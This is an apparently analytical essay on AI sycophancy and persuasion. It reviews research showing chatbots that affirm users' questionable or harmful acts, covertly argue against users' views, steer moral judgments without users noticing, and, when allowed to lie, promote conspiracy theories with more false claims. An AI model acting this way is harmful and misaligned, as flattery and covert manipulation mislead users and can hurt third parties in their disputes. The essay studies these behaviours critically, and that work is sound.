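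A model can clear both sides of a conflict without contradicting itself. In one pair, the original poster had refused to help their mother after she said "you know nothing". In the retelling, the mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter young and stupid. GPT-4o cleared both, but they were asking about different acts. A retold story may also leave out facts that counted against the new narrator. And the models couldn't answer that nobody was at fault, which is sometimes the fairest verdict. On the other hand, Cheng and colleagues counted only explicit verdicts, so they missed replies that took the narrator's side without giving one.

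How often a model clears both sides depends heavily on how a developer sets it up. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) repeated the test with four personas. The baseline persona cleared both sides in 24.6% of pairs, an objective one in 19.4% and a strongly sycophantic one in 62.7%. Long conversations seem to make the problem worse. In a test of romantic advice, *Sweet Talkers* (2026) found modest differences between the first answers models gave the two sides, and wider differences in the follow-ups. Models became more likely to affirm the user's ethical stance as the conversation went on, though Gemini 3 Flash changed much less than GPT-5 Mini.

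*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found, however, that models accommodate only moral views fairly close to their own. How close varies by model. If that holds for abortion, Anna and Beth are most likely to get opposite verdicts when both are moderates.

Even if moral truth is relative, the assistant's two answers probably conflict. A relativist might say that "abortion is wrong" is true for Anna and false for Beth, just as "it's noon" can be true in London and false in Tokyo. But relativists usually tie the truth of a moral statement to the standards of the person making it, or of that person's society. Here the assistant is making the statement, and whatever standards it has don't change between conversations. If Anna and Beth live in the same town, a cultural relativist would have to say that at least one answer is false.

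The defence works only if the assistant's statement means "abortion is wrong by your standards". That may be true, but it describes Anna's standards when she asked about abortion. She would probably also mistake it for independent support.

Expressivism gives no better cover. Someone who cheers for both teams hasn't said anything false, but neither team should be flattered.

### Speaking from the user's values

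An assistant could say explicitly that its conclusions depend on the user's premises. It might tell Anna that if a foetus has the moral status of a person from conception, that is a strong reason to think abortion wrong. It might tell Beth that if moral status begins with consciousness, this objection doesn't apply to early abortions. The two statements are compatible, so this approach removes the contradiction and most of the dishonesty. Anna and Beth could read each other's conversations without feeling misled.

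A user's values often don't settle the question. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1971 that abortion can be permissible even if the foetus is a person, because a right to life doesn't include a right to use someone else's body. Don Marquis argued in 1989 that abortion is usually wrong whether or not the foetus is already a person, because it deprives the foetus of a future like ours. So an assistant that goes straight from Anna's premise to "wrong" and from Beth's to "permissible" skips the arguments each of them most needs to hear, and presents the verdict each expected as if it followed from her values.

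As with the nurse's principles, the assistant is reasoning honestly only if it could reach an unwelcome conclusion. Speaking from the user's values also doesn't help people who don't share them and have to live with the user's decisions.

### Taking a moral view on someone's word

Philosophers disagree about whether people should accept moral views on another's word. Hills asks whether you may rely on a friend to tell you if eating meat is permissible. Trusting the friend about whether animals can suffer seems fine. But if she says only that eating them is wrong, and you believe it because she said so, many people feel that something is amiss. Philosophers call a moral verdict given without reasons pure moral testimony. In a similar case from Covaci (2019), deferring to a professor about physics seems fine, but deferring to a reliable moral expert about capital punishment doesn't.

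Hills explains the unease by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. To understand why something is wrong, you need to be able to follow an explanation and give one in your own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar but not identical cases. You can't get these abilities by being told the answer, just as you can't learn to swim from a description. Hills also thinks that an act has full moral worth only if you do it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right has done the right thing, but not for those reasons. Asking for advice and weighing it is fine on this view, because you are exercising your own understanding.

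Sarah McGrath argued that moral deference raises a puzzle for moral realists. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, quotes her argument that if some people are better placed than others to discover moral facts, deferring to them should seem "no more peculiar than deference about scientific matters or geography". If it does seem more peculiar, perhaps morality doesn't consist of facts of that kind. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers realists a reply. Deferring to someone no better placed than you looks suspicious on any subject, and in morality we may be deferring to equals.

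Sliwa denies that there is anything to explain, since people constantly take moral advice for good reasons. In one example, Tom and Sara want to know whether it would be fair to ask Tom's richer parents to pay more toward their wedding. They would benefit if the answer were yes, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust and who has nothing to gain. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony doesn't produce understanding but argues that this makes it less than ideal rather than bad. Hills herself accepts that relying on testimony is sometimes acceptable, since some people's own judgment is too biased or undeveloped to trust.

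Mirroring does badly by both sides' standards. Tom and Sara asked a friend to escape their own bias. If they instead ask a mirroring assistant and hint at the answer they want, it presents their own biased view as a second opinion. On Hills's view, a user who hears "you're right" has gained none of the abilities that make up understanding. The user already held the belief, so they didn't take it on the assistant's word but only became surer of it.

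Robert Howell's account of moral testimony is more favorable to mirroring, though. He argues that the problem with moral testimony is its effect on character, because a borrowed view may not fit with a person's feelings, motives and other beliefs. A view the user already holds is more likely to fit. So if people are going to accept an assistant's verdicts without thinking, Howell has more reason to worry about an assistant that corrects them than about one that agrees. Hills's objection applies to both assistants, because a user who drops a moral view on a chatbot's word understands no more than one who keeps it for the same reason.

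### The other person in the quarrel

Moral questions are often about how to treat somebody else, so a user's mistake can harm someone who never used the assistant. The best-known evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), whose paper in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. People endorsed what the asker had done or planned in 39% of general requests for advice. The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, which would put the models near 90%.

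That rate covers only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such replies to 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and took no explicit side on the rest. When Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of harmful or dishonest acts, a category that included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The Decoder describes a milder case, in which someone hung their trash on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

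Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected to the human comparison in a July 2026 letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. According to Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argued that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they flatter each other too. This is a fair point, because strangers on Reddit win votes for blunt verdicts and never have to see the poster again, whereas a friend might have been kinder about the trash.

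In their reply, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, a neutral outside opinion and an editor. They defended comparing AI with people who have no stake in the quarrel, since users often see AI as neutral. The results also held with judgments from paid crowdworkers. They said it is still unknown whether close friends would agree more or less than Reddit users. If friends agree a lot more, the 49% figure overstates how unusual the models are, but a user who wanted a neutral opinion still didn't get one.

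Meng's objection doesn't affect the experiments, because they compared AI replies with each other. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels, in the place of someone Reddit users had blamed, and read a reply that either backed or criticized what that person had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. Across the three experiments, participants were more convinced that they were right, and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, when the AI agreed with them.

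Agreement had a larger effect in the two versions with imagined quarrels, where it raised participants' sense of being right by about 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, than in the live chats, where it raised it by 1.0 point. It lowered their willingness to make amends by about 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Neither a warm tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply affected their sense of being right or their willingness to make amends.

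Cheng and colleagues suggest that the effect arose partly because the agreeing replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This resembles mirroring a user's views by choosing which facts to mention.

All of these results compare agreement with criticism. Everyone in the experiments got advice, so the gap could arise because agreement hardened people's positions, criticism softened them, or both. Cheng and colleagues write that uncritical affirmation may leave users worse off than if they had never asked for advice, but their experiments can't show this. They also considered a neutral version, but found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the one large study that included a group without a chat, found that an ordinary assistant moved people away from their initial leanings, although its tasks weren't personal quarrels.

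Ryu and colleagues compared two kinds of sycophancy with a neutral approach in an experiment on moral dilemmas, which they presented at a 2026 computational linguistics conference. Each of 31 Korean participants discussed three dilemmas with GPT-4o, such as whether to report a friend who has confessed to a crime when the police suspect an innocent person. In the active version of sycophancy, the model praised the participant's choice and criticized the alternative. In the passive version, it withheld judgment and said things like "whatever you choose is valid". In the neutral version, it set out the pros and cons of every option and asked challenging questions.

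Confidence rose by 9.0 points out of 100 with active sycophancy, 8.4 with passive sycophancy and 4.7 with the neutral version. Participants also gave less open-minded answers after both sycophantic versions, which didn't differ significantly. The passive result matters for the relativist defence because "whatever you choose is valid" is close to what a crude relativist would say. Most participants found it insincere, but some took it as approval. An assistant that tries to avoid taking sides on a moral question this way may still strengthen the user's view.

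The experiment is small, with invented dilemmas and one short conversation about each. Participants changed their choice in only about three of 93 sessions (3.2%), so the innocent suspect's fate would nearly always have been the same whichever version the participant talked to. Greater confidence could still affect third parties later, for example by making someone less willing to listen when the friend or the suspect's family objects. Myra Cheng has a broader worry, that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations (Stanford, 2026). This is unconfirmed, since experiments with single conversations can't test it.

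Whether being less willing to apologize harms the other person depends on who was at fault. In the imagined quarrels, Reddit's verdict gives some reason to think that an apology was due, but nobody checked who was at fault in the quarrels discussed in the live chats. Some of those 800 people had probably done nothing wrong, and a critical chatbot may have talked them into apologizing to someone who had mistreated them. People whose partners have bullied them for years are often already too ready to take the blame, and taking their side might be both kinder and more accurate.

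An assistant usually can't tell these cases apart, because it hears only one side. Suppose a couple quarrel about money and each describes the quarrel to an assistant. If it tells each of them that they did nothing wrong, each becomes surer that the other should apologize first. Cheng and colleagues studied only one party to each conflict, so nobody knows how often this happens. A mutual friend might also flatter them both, but she would hear both accounts and have to face both people afterwards.

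## Is it better for an assistant to argue against the user?

An assistant that tells both partners in a quarrelling couple they did nothing wrong could argue with each of them instead. That would end the flattery, but the assistant would then be trying to change people's minds, which chatbots do well. In the largest experiments, a conversation of about nine minutes moved political opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Everyday influence looks much weaker, since users' views hardly changed when a chatbot quietly contradicted them for eight weeks.

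An assistant that always argued against the user would give supporters of the death penalty the case for abolition and opponents the case for keeping it. Its answers would depend on the user's opinion, as a mirroring assistant's do, so they would be no better a guide to whether executions deter murder. In Batista and Griffiths's number game, examples picked to refute people's guesses helped them less than examples picked at random. A better alternative to mirroring is an assistant that follows the evidence and contradicts the user when the evidence does. It would still persuade people, so it matters how it persuades them and who decides what it argues for.

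### Persuasion and manipulation

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as changing people's minds with reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process by deceiving them. Philosophers call the exchange of such reasons rational persuasion, and most regard it as a respectful way to influence someone. If an assistant tells the retired nurse how many death-row prisoners courts have exonerated, she can check the number and decide that it doesn't change her view.

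People agree less about what makes an influence manipulative. One account is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason, as people once feared subliminal advertising would. This account is incomplete, since a con artist manipulates victims while giving them plenty to reason about. It may also be too broad, because a friendly voice can influence someone without engaging their reasoning, and few people would call that manipulation.

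Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulation is closer to trickery. A manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the manipulator's own standards. A salesman who stirs up fear of burglars he knows to be rare is manipulating his customer, but a neighbour who gives the same warning because he sincerely overestimates the risk is only mistaken. Suppose a company has its assistant describe one botched execution to the nurse in harrowing detail, because that changes more minds than statistics do. Even if every word is true, the staff are tricking her if they think she will give the case more weight than it deserves.

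Other philosophers also count pressure short of coercion as manipulation, such as nagging or making someone feel guilty. An assistant that brought up executions whenever the nurse asked for a recipe, or implied that only a callous person could support them, would be pressuring her without saying anything false. A challenging assistant is more likely to do this than a mirroring one. Mirroring is closer to trickery when it presents facts that suit her as though they were a fair selection. But Noggle's account requires intent, so developers who produce a sycophantic model by accident haven't tricked anyone. They are harder to excuse if they keep selling the model once they know it is sycophantic.

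The philosopher Moti Gorin has argued that people can manipulate others even with good reasons, if they choose those reasons only because they are persuasive. One way of training a chatbot to persuade fits this description rather well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, whether or not its argument was sound.

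Rational persuasion also requires the listener to examine the reasons, and people may do this less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Participants thought they were talking to either an AI or another person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against their initial position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think of an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. A weak argument may therefore go unchallenged because it came from a chatbot, though arguing back less isn't clearly bad, since people often do it just to defend their pride.

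### How far one conversation moves people

The best-known election experiment is by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Nature*. A commentary in the same journal, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful, keep to facts and tailor its arguments to the participant's stated preferences. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

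The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed personality, and they had more effect on opponents than on supporters. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, and Harris supporters moved more than two points toward Trump after talking to the pro-Trump one. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland. In a Massachusetts experiment on legalizing psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits, presumably because few voters had settled views.

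Hackenburg and colleagues ran three much larger experiments, in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position and compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and between 36% and 42% of its immediate effect remained a month later.

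Personalization made the models only slightly more persuasive, raising the effect by 0.43 points across all the methods tested. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that also included nine facts such as age, gender and party. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results should ease the fear that an assistant that knows someone's politics can talk them into anything, but they don't fully answer it, because an assistant may store far more about a user after years of conversation.

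Hackenburg and colleagues tested moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral concerns. It persuaded people significantly less than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The best strategy was to give the listener a lot of facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

Newer models seem even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) compared models with human persuaders, including ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and four world champion debaters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the models moved people's views about 5 points further than elite debaters and professional canvassers did.

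### More facts, more false ones

It is encouraging that the AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, because that looks like rational persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied AI conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was clearly weaker only when the researchers stopped the AI from using evidence and reasoned counterargument. Halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference.

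The most persuasive models were often the least accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate overall. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also estimated that a chatbot combining everything that raised persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

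Making claims false doesn't seem to make them more persuasive. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, and it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model told to produce many facts includes more false ones. If so, a company could insist on accuracy without greatly reducing its model's ability to persuade honestly.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by having 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. Telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote a conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 almost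 entirely refused to promote one.

People who heard the AI argue for a conspiracy also rated it as more informative and collaborative than people who heard it argue against one, and they reported more trust in AI. So people's feeling that they were given good reasons is a poor test of whether they were. The nurse can check any single claim, but she can't check 25 of them during a nine-minute chat, and even accurate claims may be a biased selection.

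In the election experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, across countries and models. An assistant that argued against every user might therefore give left-wing users less accurate information than right-wing users, while one that mirrored every user might give right-wing users the less accurate information.

### Moral judgments

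Moral judgments might be harder to shift than political opinions, which often rest on facts that people haven't looked into. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 young people in Hong Kong. On a nine-point scale, participants rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and had neutral, non-moral conversations about the other four with another chatbot.

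The design closely matches this question because the persuasive chatbot nearly always argued against the user. It argued for leniency when someone rated an act above the midpoint of five, and for strictness when they rated it below five. In the main analysis, harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 immediately after the conversation and to 7.0 two weeks later. Lenient ratings rose more, from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only about half the participants had given any lenient ratings. Ratings stayed about the same after the neutral conversations.

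Ratings at follow-up didn't differ significantly from those given straight after the chat, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening over the two weeks. The chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way on a second try anyway. The researchers report that a separate check ruled this out as the explanation.

Calling the result a change in "core moral values" is too strong. Participants changed their ratings of a few short scenarios, but their views on how severely to punish the same acts changed little and inconsistently. Someone might decide that favouring a relative is a bit less bad than they first thought and still hold the same general view of fairness.

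Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that they didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, because a person can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to influence them. If the conclusion is right, though, the experiment shows how challenging a user can be unethical. Participants thought they were discussing a scenario, while the chatbot was steering them toward a target that depended on their own answer.

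### Does a challenge backfire?

A common argument for mirroring is that challenging people only makes them hold their views more firmly. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports such an effect. In the study, 336 Americans discussed US defence spending with a chatbot that argued for an increase, argued for a decrease or stayed neutral. Participants rated their preferred level of spending from 1 to 8 before and after the discussion.

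Average spending preferences rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that argued for an increase, fell by 0.44 with the one that argued for a decrease, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Only the effect of the chatbot arguing for an increase differed significantly from that of the neutral one. Wise and colleagues report that a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that argued for cuts, and that more than half of liberals resisted the one that argued for more spending, with both groups reinforcing their positions.

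The comparison with the neutral chatbot makes this look much less like a backlash. Twelve of 35 conservatives wanted higher spending after hearing the case for cuts, but so did nine of 35 who had talked to the neutral chatbot. Among liberals who heard the case for more spending, 11% moved further against it, compared with 13% after a neutral conversation. Most of the liberals who "resisted" didn't change their answer. Of all the liberals who heard the case, 37% came to favour higher spending, compared with 13% in the neutral group, so the challenge seems to have persuaded a good number of them.

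The study is exploratory and covers one issue, and 178 of the 514 people recruited didn't finish or didn't qualify for the analysis. It also provides little evidence about people with extreme views, because the researchers grouped everyone from "slightly" to "extremely" liberal together. Wise and colleagues themselves cite much larger experiments on factual corrections, in which backlash was rare. The two big persuasion studies are also evidence against backlash, since chatbots changed the views of people who disagreed with them more than anyone else's.

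The more serious practical problem may be that people avoid assistants that challenge them. Rathje and colleagues found that people thought disagreeable chatbots were biased and preferred agreeable ones. A reputation for bias could also make an assistant's challenges less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a mistaken economic belief they held, and ChatGPT persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. If an assistant regularly argued with conservatives, politicians would soon tell them it was biased, and conservatives might stop listening even when it was right.

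An assistant can bring in the other side more gently. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some people argued for their own view while an AI presented counterarguments, and others were asked to argue against their own view. Hearing the counterarguments immediately softened people's attitudes toward the other side. Making the opposing case may have helped people understand it, with a benefit that came later and lasted longer, but the evidence for this comes from a small follow-up. About 17% of those asked to argue against their own view didn't, which suggests that many ordinary users would also decline.

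### Eight weeks of quiet disagreement

All of these experiments had people discuss an assigned subject with a chatbot, whereas real users decide what to talk about and can leave. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment much closer to everyday use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

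Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If attitudes follow a bell curve, covert argument would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile, and the open conversation would move them to the 64th.

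The open conversation came at the end, so its effect presumably had less time to fade. If it faded as quickly as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, about 0.13 to 0.15 SD would remain after a month, which is still around four times the effect of the covert campaign.

Covert argument may have failed because the policy rarely came up. People mostly use chatbots for other things, and a remark about tariffs is easy to skip when it appears in the middle of help with a spreadsheet. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder. Tadepalli finds no evidence of persuasion in the wider world on the scale that laboratory results would suggest. Such effects would be hard to spot among everything else that moves public opinion, but the field experiment had a control group and still found almost no effect.

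Kalla's experiment is relevant to mirroring even though it didn't test an assistant that agreed with people. If a chatbot designed to push an opinion barely changed users' views in two months, an assistant with a slight accidental slant probably doesn't change them much through passing remarks either. Princeton's researchers found only a small slant in ChatGPT's election answers, and it favoured views that users already held. The experiment therefore makes it look less likely that mirroring slowly changes people's views without anyone noticing, which is one of the more alarming ideas about it.

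The evidence from the covert chatbot doesn't rule out every way mirroring could matter. That chatbot pushed one policy, whereas an assistant that mirrors a user can do so on any subject they raise. People may also resist agreement less than disagreement, and agreement could make them surer of a view without changing it. Most importantly, someone who asks an assistant whether their state should abolish the death penalty is already paying attention. That conversation is more like the open one than the covert one, so the answer could have a larger effect.

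The result is just as much of a problem for people who want assistants to correct their users gradually. Slipping counterarguments into unrelated conversations is hard to justify ethically, and it apparently doesn't work.

### When one company does the persuading

If a friend tells the nurse over dinner that she is wrong about executions, she can argue back and may change the friend's mind. The friend also influences only a few people. When an AI assistant makes the same argument, it is closer to a campaign, because the company behind it can reach hundreds of millions of people. Most of them came for help with something else, and no user's reply will change the answer the next person gets.

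That makes consent more important. Someone who asks for objections to their view has agreed to hear them, and someone who asks a direct question about abolition can expect relevant facts they may not like. Someone who wants a letter proofread hasn't agreed to hear either. The covert arm of the field experiment would be objectionable as a commercial product even though it had almost no effect, just as trying to deceive someone is objectionable even if it fails.

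An honest persuader loses little by disclosing that it is trying to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect. People in the *Nature* election experiments also knew about the attempt, according to Nature Asia (2025). So companies can't argue that disclosure would make a good argument useless. Disclosure may also give people some protection. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested general warnings that people read before a conversation, and in one study added information about the model's motives. The approach helped, as the title indicates. Knowing why someone wants to persuade you, or what to watch out for, may matter more than just knowing that they want to.

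User consent and disclosure don't settle who should have the power to persuade users. One version of GPT-4o moved people's views 3.5 points further than another version of the same size, only because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The share of its claims that were accurate was also 12.5 percentage points lower. Nothing suggests that OpenAI intended either change, so a company may alter its influence over users without knowing it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found differences between companies. In experiments with 19,145 people, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven models tested and xAI's Grok was the least. On average, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

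Even a weak effect could matter across many users. If a company pushed 100 million users the same way on a yes-or-no issue, a shift of one percentage point would mean a million people changing sides. An assistant that argued against whatever each user believed would change the total less, because shifts in opposite directions would mostly cancel out. It would narrow the gap between the sides without favouring either one much. The danger is greatest when a company chooses to correct only some opinions.

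Vargiu and Nai ask who controls this capacity. They expect that future regulation of campaigns will need openness about what developers train models to do, along with limits on political outreach. Finding voters and getting them to talk to a chatbot is expensive for a campaign, but the owner of a popular assistant has already reached them. Simon cites an estimate that, with the cost of reaching people included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

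### Is agreement the safer mistake?

Defenders of mirroring can accept all of this and still argue that wrongly agreeing with a user is safer than wrongly disagreeing. An assistant that argues someone out of a correct view creates an error, while one that agrees with someone who is already wrong leaves their view unchanged. A company that doesn't know who is right about the death penalty has some reason to prefer mistakes it didn't cause, and people generally judge those who do harm more severely than those who fail to prevent it. Mirroring also avoids pushing all users toward the same view.

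An assistant that agrees with users can also change their views by strengthening them. In the election experiments, voters who talked to a chatbot that supported their own candidate became more committed to that candidate. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* likewise reports that the chatbots strengthened existing views, though they appeared to have a larger effect on voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Part of that difference may arise because supporters start near the top of the scale and have little room to move up.

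The defence-spending study allows a rough comparison between arguing for a user's side and arguing against it. Among liberals, 35% lowered their preferred spending after hearing the case for cuts, compared with 13% after a neutral conversation. When the chatbot argued for more spending, 37% raised their preferred spending, again compared with 13%. If liberals generally lean toward cuts, arguments for their own side influenced about as many of them as arguments against it. The groups were small, and being liberal is only a rough guide to a person's view of the defence budget, but nothing in these results suggests that arguments for one's own side have no effect.

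A person's views would also have changed over time without the assistant. Suppose the nurse rates her support for the death penalty at 80 out of 100, and an even-handed account of the latest research would have lowered it to 60. If a mirroring assistant leaves out that research and she stays at 80, surveys before and after would show no change, but her support is 20 points higher than it would otherwise have been. If she asked the question directly, the company can't easily excuse the omission as merely withholding a benefit.

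So the argument from safety works best when the assistant doesn't need to discuss politics. If the nurse wants a recipe, leaving her opinions alone is respectful and, judging by the field experiment, makes little difference. The argument is much weaker when she asks a real political question, because any answer she takes seriously may influence her, including one that agrees with her.

Errors that an assistant argues people into may also be easier to undo than the argument implies. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of a misleading conversation. An assistant that follows the evidence could supply such a correction when its developers discovered the mistake, whereas a mirroring assistant would agree with the user's new belief.

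## Does mirroring create echo chambers and weaken democratic deliberation?

An assistant that keeps agreeing with the retired nurse can also affect how she votes on whether her state keeps the death penalty, and how she argues about it with her brother, who wants to abolish it. Critics fear that mirroring will put people like them in private echo chambers, making them worse at arguing with each other and quicker to despise each other.

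The theoretical case that mirroring creates echo chambers and weakens democratic deliberation is much stronger than the empirical evidence. Mirroring mostly leaves opposing voices out, which does less damage than teaching people to distrust them. In one large experiment, a chatbot that agreed with people reduced partisan hostility more than one that argued with them, provided it spoke as a supporter of the other party.

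### Voices left out and voices discredited

According to *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025), findings about echo chambers often can't be compared because researchers define the term in many different ways, and sometimes don't define it at all. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen made an influential attempt to clarify it. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear relevant voices, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, they have also learned to distrust those voices. If all the nurse's friends happen to support the death penalty, she is in an epistemic bubble. If they have also convinced her that abolitionists lie about wrongful convictions, she is in an echo chamber.

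The remedies differ too. Showing someone the evidence they have missed can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, whose members expect outsiders to present such evidence. Nguyen argues that echo chambers exploit people's need to trust others, since nobody can check most of what they know. Even someone who reasons carefully can go wrong if the people around them taught them to trust the wrong sources.

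By this definition, an assistant that picks facts to suit the nurse puts her in a bubble. She doesn't hear about wrongful convictions, but she has learned nothing that would stop her from believing her brother when he mentions them. She can also leave the bubble by asking for the other side, if it occurs to her. Bisbee and colleagues found that chatbots suggested separate news outlets to liberal and conservative characters. Following those suggestions would enlarge the bubble, because the user would miss the same voices outside the chat.

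Mirroring comes closer to creating an echo chamber when the user expresses distrust of opponents. If the nurse writes that abolitionists are liars and the assistant agrees, it helps discredit them. Audits have mostly scored positions on policy rather than remarks about opponents, so there is little evidence of how often this happens. Rathje's participants saw a chatbot's disagreement as bias. Even if an assistant never disparages opponents, someone used to its agreement might start to see other people's disagreement the same way, though nobody has shown that this happens.

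Nguyen thinks people usually leave an echo chamber by coming to trust somebody outside it. One of his examples is Derek Black, whose family raised him to be a leader of American white nationalism, and who left the movement after a Jewish fellow student befriended him. An assistant that someone has relied on for years may have some of that trust. It could tell them things they would dismiss in a newspaper, but it won't if it mirrors their views.

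### The paper that called chatbots echo chambers

The echo chamber charge dates from the early days of ChatGPT. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) tested five chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and two much smaller and older models, on 333 plain statements of opinion that a linguist had edited from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. The researchers labelled each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. On average the chatbots agreed 3.02 times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.63 to 6.22. One of the small models readily agreed that feminists are "instable", while ChatGPT objected to the claim that religious people don't acknowledge scientific discoveries.

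Nehring and colleagues define an echo chamber as a tendency to agree with users' opinions. This definition includes neither of Nguyen's two conditions, and their study couldn't test for them because no people took part and the model's replies can't show whom users would come to distrust. The study also doesn't separate mirroring from the model's own leanings. About 60% of the statements favoured feminism, legal abortion, atheism or concern about the climate, and a model that leans that way by default would agree with many of them regardless of who expressed them.

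In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), simulated users with assigned politics argued with models for five turns. By the last turn, the models accepted the user's argument in 39.2% of replies and built on it in another 15.3%. But they were 36.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's, and the gap with radical right-wing users was 54.2 points. Much of this difference may come from the models' default slant, since left-wing users often defend positions the models would take anyway, but the same product would still reinforce some users' views and oppose those of others.

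### Why democracy is supposed to need opponents

A bubble harms democracy only if citizens need to hear the other side. Mill made the best-known argument that they do in *On Liberty*, where he claimed that people who have heard only one side of a dispute don't properly understand even that side. The nurse may have good reasons for supporting the death penalty, but if she can't answer the case against it, she has no grounds for preferring her view to her brother's. Mill added that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from a teacher's summary.

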